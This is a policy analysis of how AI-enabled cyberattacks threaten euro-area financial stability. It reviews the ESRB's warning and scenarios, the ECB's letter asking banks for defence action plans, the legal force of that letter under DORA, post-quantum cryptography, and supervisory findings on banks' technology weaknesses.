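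The data on attacks are weaker. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which broadened its inclusion rules on 1 February 2023, and that may explain part of the rise since then. Recent months are incomplete because some reports arrive late, and the database omits many ransomware attacks. The article describes how an attack could spread through interrupted operations, financial links and lost confidence, but we cannot predict from past incident counts and AI test scores how far a disruption would spread.

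Gardó and colleagues see benefits as well as risks in outsourcing. A large provider may have specialists that a bank could not hire, and early access to frontier models to protect its customers. Moving to such a provider could therefore make each bank safer but leave the system with a single point of failure. The few suppliers of critical IT services that worry the ECB are American, according to Journal du Net's *La BCE plaide pour une coopération accrue face aux cyberattaques* (2026).

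### When payments stop

The ESRB considers financial market infrastructures particularly vulnerable to systemic stress because they are hard to replace. They include payment systems, clearing houses (which guarantee a trade if the buyer or seller fails) and settlement systems (which exchange securities for money). A customer whose bank stops working can open an account elsewhere, but banks have no such alternative if the system that moves money between them fails. In the euro area, for example, banks send large payments to each other through T2, which the ECB and the national central banks run.

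Even if T2 works, an attack on one large bank can halt payments at others. Suppose Bank A is due to send Bank B €300 million at 10 a.m., and Bank B plans to use €250 million of it to pay Bank C at 11 a.m. At 9 a.m., an attack stops Bank A from making payments. Bank B can pay from its reserves, borrow the money or wait. If it waits, Bank C has the same problem an hour later. Nobody has lost any money yet, but payments have stopped at two banks that were not attacked. Other banks may then hold on to their cash as a precaution, which makes the shortage worse.

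The economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee tried to measure this effect in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022) by simulating attacks with data from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. In their simulations, if any one of the five most active US banks could not send payments, the disruption would significantly affect other banks making up, on average, 38% of the network. The damage would be much greater if banks reacted by hoarding cash. These results depend on the economists' assumptions about banks' behaviour.

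*Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), by Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft, describes a real attack that disabled a technology supplier to several US banks for more than a day. These banks had difficulty sending payments, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time. Other banks received less money than they expected, as Bank B did in the example. Those with plenty of reserves used them, while others borrowed from the Federal Reserve or from other banks. These responses kept the trouble from spreading further.

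In the real case, an attack on a supplier affected banks that were not its customers, which shows that the damage can spread this way. It spread no further because banks had cash or could borrow it. Whether they could do so again would depend on the size of the attack and how much money was available that week. A central bank can lend a bank money to replace payments it has not received, but this does not help if the bank cannot send payments.

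Doubts about a bank's data would be harder to resolve than an outage. After a power cut, a bank can switch its machines back on and continue where it left off. If an attacker has secretly changed account balances for two weeks, the latest backup contains the false figures too. The bank has to find the last correct records and reconstruct every payment since then, while other banks decide whether to trust its messages.

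### Would customers withdraw their money?

A cyberattack can become a financial problem if customers lose confidence in a bank and withdraw their money, because banks lend out most of what customers deposit. Suppose a bank has €500 million of deposits and keeps €75 million in cash and in bonds it can sell within a day. If customers move a tenth of their deposits elsewhere after an attack, the bank can pay out the €50 million. If they move a fifth, it is €25 million short and has to borrow or sell loans, probably at a loss, and this can cost it more than the attack itself.

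The ESRB writes that repeated disruptions could trigger "irrational responses", including transfers to other countries, but moving money may be sensible for an individual customer. Deposit insurance in the EU covers up to €100,000 per customer at each bank if the bank fails, but it does not help customers who cannot pay their rent because the bank's app is down. A company that cannot pay its staff for three days has good reason to keep a second account afterwards, even if it is certain that its money is safe.

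Withdrawals after cyberattacks appear to have been small so far. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found no significant "cyber run" (a rush of withdrawals after an attack), but it did find that smaller US banks had lost modest amounts of deposits after cyberattacks, and that the effect persisted for some time. This is consistent with customers moving from small banks to larger ones, though the same may not be true of large European banks.

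The attacks in such a study were also mostly limited, and customers could see that other banks were working normally. If several banks stopped working at once, customers would not know which bank would be next. Worried customers who talk to each other online can also withdraw deposits very quickly. At Silicon Valley Bank in California, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, in a single day in March 2023. Bond losses, not a cyberattack, set off that run. Customers could not withdraw money during an outage, so the rush might come on the day the bank reopened.

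When customers move their money from a small bank to a large one, the money stays in the banking system, and the large bank could lend the small one the cash it needs. After a cyberattack, the large bank might refuse because it cannot tell whether the small bank is secure. The central bank would then have to step in.

### Three scenarios from the ESRB

To show how such troubles might develop, the ESRB wrote three short scenarios and published them "without any implied likelihood" that they will occur.

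| Scenario | Attackers | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion of trust | Criminal gangs and state-linked groups that want money | Smaller banks, other financial firms, crypto companies | One bank fails, some crypto companies go bankrupt, and deposits move to larger banks |
| Strategic intelligence gathering | Highly capable states | Large banks, central banks, supervisors | The system keeps running, but EU banks lose business to foreign rivals |
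| Coordinated disruption | Less advanced states and groups linked to them | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, and systemically important institutions | Severe short-term and long-term damage to the financial sector |

In the scenario about trust, most banks suffer only minor losses from the attacks themselves. The larger problem comes afterwards, when rating agencies downgrade small banks because cyber stress has increased, the banks' funding becomes more expensive, and more money leaves them.

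The spies in the second scenario try not to disrupt anything. Within three months they have access to most large banks and financial authorities. The banks notice oddities in their systems but dismiss most of them as noise. Over the following years, foreign competitors learn of European banks' plans in advance and outbid them. This would be costly for Europe but hard to call a financial crisis, since payments and lending continue.

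Only the coordinated attack brings the system to a halt. In that scenario, a state obtains a frontier model, infiltrates payment and settlement systems, and prepares a disinformation campaign, while intelligence services wrongly expect it to attack military and energy targets. When the state fears that the model is about to leak, it attacks early, spreads false stories to frighten the public, and then leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in.

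This scenario is possible, but several things would have to go wrong at once. Attackers would have to penetrate several well-protected systems without being stopped, the backup arrangements would have to fail, and the authorities would have to misread the warnings. The scenario also assumes that EU institutions have no comparable models. That assumption was reasonable on 1 June, when the ESRB stopped collecting data, but less so by December, when anyone could use models stronger than those of the spring.

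### Why past attacks stayed local

Banks have been under cyberattack for decades, and the damage has usually stayed with the victim, but AI may change the conditions that kept it contained. According to the ESRB, stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding, seldom overlapping, and being expensive to coordinate. Cheap, automated attacks weaken each of these protections. The first table in this section shows how a moderate rise in attack frequency could produce a kind of day that nobody had seen before.

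The attackers' motives have also protected the financial system. Criminals who demand a ransom need the bank to be able to pay it and payment systems to work so they can collect the money. States are more likely to want disruption. Tuominen (2025) explained in *Improving banks' resilience to hybrid threats* that banks are likely targets of state-sponsored attacks because they hold deposits and make payments. But states risk retaliation, and their own banks may depend on the institutions they attack. In November, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said that geopolitical considerations can limit what states do, and that the new models increase the hacking abilities of others too, Journal du Net reported.

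Among attackers, AI therefore makes the most difference to small groups that want to cause chaos and have no country to protect. Until recently, such a group would have needed many skilled people to break into a payment system. It is uncertain how far a model can replace those people, because neither AISI's tests nor the attacks the NCSC described involved anything as well defended as a settlement system.

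A local incident would probably also have to last to become a crisis. Banks can cover a few hours with reserves and a few days with loans from the central bank, but companies can withstand less delay. A hardware fault stopped T2 for several hours in February 2025 and delayed payments across Europe, but the system resumed the same day and no crisis followed. A stoppage that lasted a week, or one that left banks unsure of their records, would test arrangements that banks have used mostly in exercises. Such a stoppage would do more harm during a recession, when lenders are cautious and customers already doubt some banks.

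AI clearly makes frequent and simultaneous attacks more likely. There is much less evidence that it makes stoppages longer, and the same models may help banks find an intruder's changes and rebuild their systems. So the lack of past crises is good evidence that the financial system can absorb isolated attacks, but little evidence of how it would cope with many successful attacks in the same week.

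### Dependence on foreign AI companies

European banks depend on foreign technology companies for cloud computing and for AI models that search for vulnerabilities. If an American cloud company fails, the banks that run their systems there may stop operating within minutes. If an American AI company withdraws its model, the banks that use it continue to operate but may find their weaknesses later than attackers do.

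All but one of the leading AI providers that the financial sector uses have their headquarters outside the EU. A foreign government could order them to restrict the most advanced features, as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed. The ESRB thinks governments could use access as leverage. It also warns that if Europe's defences looked persistently weak, investors might demand higher returns from its banks and some business might move elsewhere.

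The boundary between the two kinds of dependence is becoming less clear because banks increasingly use AI in their daily work. Roughly 90% of significant euro-area banks already use it, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). The same paper cites 2024 Bank of England data showing that the market is becoming more concentrated, with the three largest providers supplying 44% of third-party AI models at UK financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and that a common provider can expose them to the same risk even if they use its AI for different tasks. A bank that could not check payments for fraud might have to delay them, so losing a model could eventually resemble losing a cloud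 service.

The threat of losing access is weaker for open-weight models. A European bank could keep one in reserve, though it would be a few months behind the leading models, and the bank would first have to make sure it was safe to use.

European law offers only partial help. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and the ESRB sees enforcing it as one way to address some of these risks. But the Act does not compel a company to offer its models in the EU. The ESRB's press release of 7 July called on the EU to build up its own capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy". Even if Europe succeeds, this will take years, and a European provider that served most banks would still be a single point of failure.

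### What the ESRB's warning obliges anyone to do

Olli Rehn, the governor of the Bank of Finland, argued in *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* that such threats were no longer just a security issue. He saw the ESRB's warning as the start of a new phase in thinking about financial stability, which had traditionally focused on matters such as banks' capital and debt.

The ESRB reportedly raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The warning mentions neither rating, but it describes what had changed. In those three months, Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and AISI found that both companies' models could take over a simulated company network. The ESRB concluded that malicious actors would probably obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, open release or their own development. It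 also knew of no fully effective way to contain the risk if many institutions were hit at once.

The warning does not legally require anyone to do anything specific. The duty to act or explain applies to the ESRB's recommendations, whereas this is a warning "of a general nature", with no deadline or list of authorities that must report back. The ESRB writes that supervisors "should" make sure payment and settlement systems are protected and that banks' boards are committed to reducing the risk. It also wants measures that give all member states adequate access to new AI models, because limiting access to a few countries or types of institution would divide the single market. A supervisor that ignored the warning would not be penalised, but it would face awkward questions from its colleagues on the ESRB's board.

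The ESRB has made the most definite commitment, which is to reassess developments every quarter and consider further action that could include a formal recommendation. The three European Supervisory Authorities backed the ESRB's warning and began clarifying what they expect of financial firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). Banks' binding duties come from DORA and from their supervisors, and the ESRB cited the ECB's request for action plans as an example of what it had in mind.

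## What did the ECB ask banks to do, and can it force them?

The ECB asked each significant institution for a plan to protect itself against faster and more frequent cyberattacks, covering six areas from exposed systems to crisis management. The letter is not legally binding, and Buch worded most of the detailed advice as suggestions. But much of it concerns duties that banks already have under DORA, and the ECB can enforce its supervisory requirements with binding orders, higher capital requirements and fines.

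### How the letter came about

Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the Supervisory Board, warned banks publicly on 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. In the interview *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (ECB, 2026), he called the model "a game-changer in cybersecurity". Euro-area banks could not use Mythos at the time, but Elderson told them this was "not an excuse for inaction" and that they should search for vulnerabilities with the AI tools they had. He also wanted them to fix minor vulnerabilities right away, because an attacker could combine several into a serious attack. Large US banks with early access were already rushing to fix scores of weaknesses Mythos had found, according to Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

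On 26 May the ECB held an online meeting with more than 300 participants from companies, public bodies and trade associations. Free Malaysia Today's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026) reports that a source told the news agency AFP the meeting was meant to support "the preparation of action plans". The ECB therefore had such plans in mind six weeks before it asked for them. The ECB also wanted US banks to tell European ones what they had learned from Mythos, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. CPO Magazine reports that one unnamed US bank was invited to do so.

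A week later, Elderson (2026) announced in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* that the ECB would send banks a "dear CEO letter". To show that money alone does not keep a bank running, he cited the 2023 ransomware attack on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The attack disrupted the settlement of US government bond trades, and the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

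Buch's letter followed on 7 July. According to *The ECB's AI Cybersecurity Letter to Banks Is Also a Quantum Announcement* (Ivezic, 2026), it was the first on the ECB's page of letters to banks since March 2022, and the first ever there about a technology threat. Earlier letters dealt with matters such as dividends, pay and risky corporate loans.

### The six areas of the action plan

The first annex to Buch's letter lists possible actions "for consideration" in six areas, four for the short term and two for the longer term.

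The first area begins with a list of all the bank's technology, including software from other companies and the open-source components inside it, because a bank can't protect systems it has forgotten about. If a widely used component turns out to have a vulnerability, a bank with a good list can find every program that contains it within minutes. It may otherwise have to ask every supplier. Buch also wants banks to have as few systems as possible that outsiders can reach over the internet. Switching off an unused test server, for example, removes all its vulnerabilities without a patch. She suggests that banks begin repairs at the perimeter, the boundary between their network and the outside world, and then turn to cloud and internal systems. She adds that attacks can also come from inside.

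The second area is patching. Buch expects banks to install more patches more often, and to have enough staff and a quick procedure for emergency changes. She also expects their contracts with suppliers to reflect this. Some banks would have to renegotiate, which may be difficult for a small bank that buys from a large cloud company.

Buch's advice on patching is milder than Elderson's in May. She asks for "rapid, risk-based remediation", so a bank can leave some vulnerabilities for later. Her advice is more realistic for a bank that receives more patches than it can test.

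For monitoring, Buch suggests only that banks watch logs and network traffic more closely for signs of an intruder. She lets each bank decide whether software may lock a suspicious account by itself or a person must check first. The title of this area includes "AI-enabled defensive capabilities", but she does not specify which ones. Elsewhere in the annex, she accepts AI tools if banks assess the tools' risks and keep people in charge of them.

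Banks also needed access to good tools. The European Commission and ENISA planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how AI companies can give European organisations advanced models for cyber defence, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026).

The fourth area is management and money. Boards should check whether the bank has the budget, staff and tools for this work, and should revise its risk limits. A board might decide, for example, that critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems must be fixed within three days. If the staff can't meet that limit, the board has to pay for more staff or openly accept more risk. The bank should also train employees and inform customers. It remains "fully accountable" for services it buys, so it needs to know whether its suppliers can keep up with faster patching. It could ask each supplier how long its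 last ten critical patches took.

The two longer-term areas are about limiting what attackers can do once they get in, on the assumption that some will. Buch suggests dividing the network into segments. If all 3,000 of a bank's machines can connect to each other, an attacker who takes over one can reach the rest. Segmentation could restrict that machine to the four others it needs for its work, so the attacker would have to break through another barrier to get further. Buch also recommends "zero-trust principles" and "least privilege". Zero trust means that the bank keeps checking users, devices and programs even when they are inside the network. Least privilege means that each account can do only what its owner's job requires.

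The ECB asked banks to replace outdated systems or, where they can't, add other protection around them. This is probably the slowest and most expensive request in the letter. A bank that needs four years to replace its main accounting system could only put milestones into its October plan. Barriers inside the network slow attackers down, which helps if the bank has staff who notice the intrusion, but they don't guarantee safety. OpenAI's newest models later got through AISI's well-protected simulated network.

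The last area is response and recovery. Buch wants banks to test their backups and practise responding to very fast attacks, ransomware, a zero-day vulnerability that affects many systems, and the loss of a cloud service. A bank might learn from such a test that restoring its payment system takes 19 hours rather than the four it expected. In a letter to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament, Buch (2026) also encouraged banks to practise with an AI-driven attack scenario from the EU's framework for coordinating the response to systemic cyber incidents.

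The ECB also asked banks to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and repairs through secure channels. If forty banks use the same payment program and one finds a flaw in it, that bank can warn the other 39. But a list of unpatched vulnerabilities would be just as useful to an attacker. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade association whose members include large banks, raised this problem with the ECB in *Frontier AI* (2026). It wanted supervisors to ask mainly for aggregate figures, and it wanted banks to be allowed to patch a vulnerability before telling anyone about it, even a regulator. It makes sense to keep unpatched vulnerabilities from the public, but AFME's proposal would also delay warnings to other banks with the same vulnerability.

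### What happens to the plans, and what banks could postpone

Banks had 116 days to write their plans. Each plan had to set out concrete measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible and a timetable. The bank's JST then discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. Buch also told banks to fix "without delay" the weaknesses that supervisors had already found. Banks with many open findings probably liked this part of the letter least, because they could not argue that the problem was new.

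The ECB also intended to compare all the banks' plans and share its conclusions with them. This could be useful because a bank knows little about how it compares with others. If it learns that most banks of its size patch exposed systems in five days and it needs 20, its board has a strong reason to act. The ECB can also see whether dozens of banks are relying on the same supplier to solve their problems. But the plans describe what banks intend to do, so a comparison would favour banks with well-written plans unless the JSTs also check what the banks have actually done.

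To free up specialists, Buch postponed some of the ECB's own demands. AFME had asked for such relief on 26 May, and got part of it:

| AFME's request | Buch's response in July |
|---|---|
| Cancel the 2026 IT Risk Questionnaire | Postponed from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Delay on-site inspections | Possible, case by case |
| Delay the simulated attacks that DORA requires | Not mentioned specifically |
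| Tolerate more downtime so that banks can install patches | No general permission |

Buch was also willing to consider giving banks more time for repairs outside the six areas if those repairs needed the same specialists. The IT Risk Questionnaire is a yearly survey of banks' technology risks, and Ivezic considers its postponement the strongest signal of urgency short of a binding decision. The postponement does suggest that the ECB took the threat seriously, but banks had also lobbied for it, and a five-month delay is a small concession for a supervisor. The delay also means the ECB would get its next full set of answers later, in a year when technology risk was changing quickly.

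AFME's request about downtime reflects a conflict between patching quickly and keeping services running. A bank that shuts down its payment app for two hours every Wednesday can patch it sooner, but customers may complain and the bank may exceed its own limits on interruptions. If supervisors criticise every interruption, banks have a reason to patch late. Buch wants procedures that allow fast repairs "while maintaining operational stability", which leaves each bank and its JST to settle how much downtime is acceptable.

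### Is the letter binding?

According to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), banks "are required to submit" a plan, while Linklaters wrote that the ECB was asking to see their plans. Linklaters' wording is closer to the legal position, because the ECB uses published letters like this one to convey "non-binding supervisory guidance or expectations". Eleven days before Buch signed the letter, the ECB (2026) confirmed that its guides, letters and reports create no new legal obligations.

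That announcement was part of an effort to simplify supervision. Banks had complained that supervisors treated voluntary guidance as law. Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, responded that supervisors should not react to a departure from a guide by itself, but should look at the underlying risk. For example, a bank with only 200 machines might skip the most fine-grained network segmentation that Buch suggests if it can show that other barriers would stop an intruder.

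Many of the letter's requests overlap with duties that banks have anyway under DORA and the technical rules that supplement it:

| Subject of the letter | Existing legal duty |
|---|---|
| List of technology assets | Yes |
| Scans for vulnerabilities | Yes, at least weekly for systems behind critical or important functions |
| Patching | Yes, by deadlines that the bank sets itself |
| Outdated systems | A risk assessment at least once a year, but no general duty to replace them |
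| Tests of recovery plans | Yes, at least once a year |
| Exchange of threat information with other firms | No, voluntary |
| AI-based defensive tools | No |
| Action plan by 31 October | No |

A bank therefore breaks the law if it has no patching procedure, regardless of what Buch writes, but not if it declines to buy an AI tool. Sending the plan a week late would not in itself break DORA either, though it would be a poor start to the bank's discussion with its Joint Supervisory Team (JST).

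Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026), in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*, advise banks that depart from guidance to record their reasons and show that their own solution works. Saying only that the guidance is non-binding would not satisfy a supervisor worried about a real risk. But if a Joint Supervisory Team criticises a bank mainly for ignoring guidance, the bank can ask which law it has broken and, if necessary, take the matter to the ECB's Administrative Board of Review or the EU courts.

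The courts may be willing to examine even informal messages. Huertas explains in *When does an informal ECB communication become a challengeable act?* that in March 2026 the EU's General Court rejected the ECB's objection that a case brought by the Spanish bank Santander was inadmissible. The order allowed the case to continue and did not decide who was right. It still gives the ECB a reason to be careful, because a bank would have a better argument for challenging a voluntary letter in court if supervisors treated it as binding.

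### What the ECB can do if a bank falls short

The JST would normally begin by discussing the problem with the bank. If the bank's protection remains weak, supervisors can give it a worse SREP score for operational risk or governance and tell it what to fix. Such qualitative measures are routine, and the ECB issued them for 100 banks in the 2025 SREP, in formal decisions or less formal "operational letters", according to the consultancy iason. MLex's *EU banks face streamlined supervisory reviews under new EBA guidelines* (2026) reported that, from January 2027, revised EBA guidelines will also strengthen how supervisors examine technology risk.

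The ECB's formal decisions are binding. The 2013 EU regulation that made it a banking supervisor allows it to order a bank to hand over information, improve its controls, present a plan for complying with the rules by a certain date, or limit activities that are too risky. Buch's letter did not oblige banks to send a plan, but the ECB can demand one from a bank with serious weaknesses.

The ECB can also raise a bank's Pillar 2 capital requirement, but this is less likely to make the bank safer from cyberattacks than an order to repair a particular weakness. If the bank in the earlier example, which has €80 million of capital, had risk-weighted assets of €500 million, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point would require €1.25 million more capital. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and the bank could borrow the same money at 3%, the extra capital would cost it about €87,500 a year,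 less than many banks would spend on one experienced security specialist. The bank already has capital to spare, so it might not have to raise any.

Buch reached a similar conclusion about the financial system as a whole. She told De Masi that the authorities responsible for its stability did not think their existing tools, such as capital buffers for all banks in a country, were the best response to cyber risk.

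The ECB can fine a bank for breaking directly applicable EU law or a binding ECB decision, but not merely for ignoring a letter. Fines can reach 10% of yearly turnover, or €5 million for a bank with a turnover of €50 million. In practice they have been much lower. The ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca about €3.1 million for reporting a 2019 cyberattack too late. It can also charge a bank up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that it fails to carry out a decision, which would be up to about €6,850 a day for the same €50 million bank.

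The ECB's work on climate risk shows how voluntary guidance can lead to a penalty. The ECB published non-binding expectations in 2020 and later issued binding decisions to banks that had made too little progress. In 2025 it imposed a €187,650 penalty on Abanca for missing a deadline in one of these decisions. Five years would be far too slow for a threat that changes every few months, but the ECB could move faster on cyber risk because DORA is already in force and many of the weaknesses are documented.

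### Should the ECB have set a deadline for patching?

Buch set a deadline for the plan but none for installing patches. Much of the annex uses phrases such as "may help" and "can support", so two banks could follow it and still patch at very different speeds.

There are good reasons not to set a fixed deadline. The right speed depends on the system, and a three-day deadline for everything would make banks install some patches without enough testing. Many banks would also install the same patch at almost the same time, so a faulty one could stop them all at once, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. And a deadline that seemed strict in July might be too generous by December if attackers became faster. A general letter could not have made a deadline legally binding anyway.

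But without a fixed time limit, a bank can set itself a comfortable deadline and then meet it. DORA's technical rules require each bank to have deadlines but don't specify how short they must be. A common limit would also help the ECB compare banks and help heads of security get money from their boards. For example, a board would find it harder to refuse a request for the six people needed to meet a three-day limit than a request for "adequate" staff.

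The ECB could have set a deadline for only the most dangerous vulnerabilities. In 2021 the US agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities it listed as exploited by attackers, generally within two weeks for new ones. These are a small share of all vulnerabilities, so the rule does not overwhelm staff. Two weeks would be slow by 2026 standards, but the ECB could have recommended a shorter deadline for exploited vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and let banks explain exceptions. This would probably have been better than no deadline. The ECB could still add one after comparing banks' plans, when it knows what they can manage.

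### Encryption, quantum computers and the December announcement

Finally, Buch wrote that banks must start adopting post-quantum cryptography now, and promised a separate letter "in due course". Banks use encryption to keep payments and passwords secret and to prove that a message comes from its sender. Common methods depend on mathematical problems, such as finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to get a very large number. Ordinary computers are thought to need far too long for this, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do it quickly. Post-quantum cryptography relies on other problems, which experts believe are hard for both kinds of computer.

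Nobody is known to have a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption, but attackers can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later if one is built. A machine built in 2035 could expose customer records that have to stay secret until 2041. Ivezic points out that AI makes this worse, because faster break-ins let attackers collect more data to decrypt.

The change will take banks years. According to the G7's *Key Considerations for Financial Sector Participants* (2026), a firm may have to find everything that depends on encryption, test whether the new methods work with its existing systems, and coordinate the change with suppliers and business partners. A bank can't switch on its own, because the banks that receive its payments must also support the new method. The new methods can also be slower. Ivezic describes a test of T2, the euro area's system for large payments, in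 which checking post-quantum signatures took 7.5 times as long as before.

The promised letter was not among the ECB's *Letters to banks* on 21 July, two weeks after Buch announced it. Ivezic expected the letter by July 2027 and thought the ECB would again ask banks for a plan by a fixed date. Under an EU roadmap, member states have until the end of 2026 to begin the transition, until 2030 to protect the most sensitive uses and until 2035 to finish.

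On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models from each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that British experts considered the discovery valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

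Buch treated AI-driven attacks as urgent and encryption as a slower problem that depended on progress in quantum computing. The announcement weakens this assumption behind the ECB's approach, because AI models running on ordinary computers have now found weaknesses in encryption too. Banks therefore can't plan only around the arrival of quantum computers. The two companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027, years before the EU's target dates.

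The remedy Buch recommended still seems right, because the companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. But banks do not know which algorithms are weak, so it is harder for them to know where to begin. They can record each system's encryption method while making the list of technology that Buch asked for. If the companies later name an algorithm, banks can use that record to find where they use it, instead of searching thousands of systems while attackers are also learning about the weakness.

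## How prepared were the banks, and what has happened since the letter?

Large euro-area banks had plans for recovering from a cyberattack well before Buch's letter, but supervisors had found technology weaknesses at nearly all of those banks. The banks' action plans were due on 31 October, and the ECB was still reviewing them on 7 December. It is too early to say how much safer the plans will make the banks, and outsiders may never learn how well any particular bank did.

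### The 2024 stress test

The ECB ran its first cyber stress test in 2024, about two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. A stress test usually estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession, but this one examined whether banks could get their systems running again after a cyberattack. According to an ECB press release distributed by Public (2024), the fictitious scenario assumed that all preventive measures had failed and that attackers had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems, which record, for example, how much money is in each customer's account.

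The test covered 109 banks. Insurance Journal's *ECB’s Cyber Security Test Shows ‘Room for Improvement’ for Banks* (2024) reported that each had to explain how it would activate its emergency procedures and restore normal operations. The ECB tested 28 of them more extensively, requiring them to carry out a real recovery and show supervisors the results. For the other 81, supervisors relied mainly on written answers and documents.

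Documents are weaker evidence of preparedness than a real recovery. Suppose a bank plans to restore a 60-terabyte database within eight hours, but its backup system can copy only three terabytes an hour. Copying alone would take 20 hours. A supervisor could easily miss this when reading the plan, but the bank would notice it on the first day of trying to restore the database.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but still had areas to improve. It wanted them to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets and better understand their dependence on critical suppliers. Each bank received its own recommendations as part of that year's SREP, and the results did not affect capital requirements.

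The test assumed that attackers had already got in, so it is still useful evidence in 2026 even if break-ins are now faster. But each bank dealt only with an attack on its own systems. If forty banks had to rebuild their databases in the same week, many would call the same few specialist firms for help, and some would have to wait. The test also did not measure how fast banks install patches, which has become much more important since.

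### What supervisors found in 2026

The SREP results of November 2026 are more recent but harder to interpret. Walker reported that nearly three-quarters of banks had received poor scores and that 92% had cyber or technology deficiencies. Diario Sabemos' *El BCE advierte a la banca* (2026) also gave the 92% figure but called the deficiencies serious.

Probably not all of these banks had "serious" deficiencies. The ECB assessed 105 banks in 2025. If it assessed about as many in 2026, some 97 had deficiencies and at most 79 had poor scores. Supervisors therefore found deficiencies at at least about 18 banks whose overall handling of the risk they still considered acceptable.

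A deficiency in SREP is a weakness that supervisors have found, such as an incomplete list of servers, a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore, or a supplier contract without a clause that DORA requires. It does not mean that anyone has broken into the bank. A bank can have all three weaknesses for years without being attacked, and a zero-day can still compromise one with no findings.

The share of banks with findings also depends on how closely supervisors look. DORA had applied for less than two years, and the ECB had made technology one of its priorities, so some findings probably concern old weaknesses that nobody had checked before. Because 92% of banks had at least one finding, the figure doesn't help distinguish well-protected banks from badly protected ones.

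The scores are more informative, since supervisors use them to judge how serious a bank's problems are. A "poor" score presumably means 3 or 4 on the four-point scale. For comparison, the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) put only about a quarter of banks in the weakest categories by overall score. The figures are only roughly comparable, because they come from different years and the overall score has finer steps, such as 3+ and 3-. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many banks with sound finances had weak technology.

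Banks' technology also doesn't seem to have improved along with their finances. In 2025 the average overall score improved from 2.6 to 2.5, the best result since 2016, while scores for operational and IT risk changed little. Much of the weakness that supervisors reported in 2026 therefore probably dates from before Mythos, though the new models made it more dangerous.

Large banks have this problem too. In 2025 the ECB named operational and IT risk among the key weaknesses of global systemically important banks, whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. Retail lenders had a larger share of weak overall scores, often partly because of operational risk. Asset managers and custodians, which manage or hold securities for clients, had the best overall scores, though a few of them also had problems in this area.

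### Why did supervisors order fewer repairs?

In 2026, the ECB imposed new qualitative measures, or orders to fix particular weaknesses, on 78 banks. The number of new measures fell by about half from the year before, according to *EZB* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA on trend.at. Of these, 33% concerned credit risk, 24% internal governance and only 12% operational risk.

Few measures dealt with operational risk even though 92% of banks had technology deficiencies, partly because supervisors don't turn every finding into a measure. Some findings go into a letter after an inspection, and the bank then has to show its JST that it has fixed the problem. The ECB has also reduced the number of measures since 2025 to concentrate on the most important shortcomings. The fall in measures is therefore poor evidence that banks have half as many problems as before.

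Some technology problems also appear under governance. The governance measures include risk data aggregation, a bank's ability to collect figures from all its systems and add them up correctly. A bank that needs two weeks to work out how much it has lent to one group of companies will probably also struggle to find out which payments went missing during an attack.

Supervisors also follow up serious findings more closely than minor ones. The ECB introduced this tiered approach in 2025, and it makes sense for a supervisor with limited staff. But in May, Elderson told banks to fix even minor vulnerabilities right away. The two policies don't directly contradict each other, because a supervisor's finding is usually broader than a single vulnerability. Still, a bank that has learned to leave minor findings until last may do the same with minor vulnerabilities.

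The 92% also combines banks that learned of a weakness last month, and may not have had time to repair it, with banks that have known of one since 2023 and have probably chosen to spend their money elsewhere. A count of old, unresolved findings would be a better guide to how seriously banks take the problem. The ECB announced with the 2026 results that it would promptly follow up severe and persistent shortcomings and take enforcement measures against banks that did not remedy them.

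### What incident reports can tell us

Published figures on actual incidents give only limited evidence of how prepared the banks were. EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* reports that about 20% of major cyber incidents involved third-party providers. This is probably the one-in-five figure from banks' DORA reports, which cover accidents as well as attacks.

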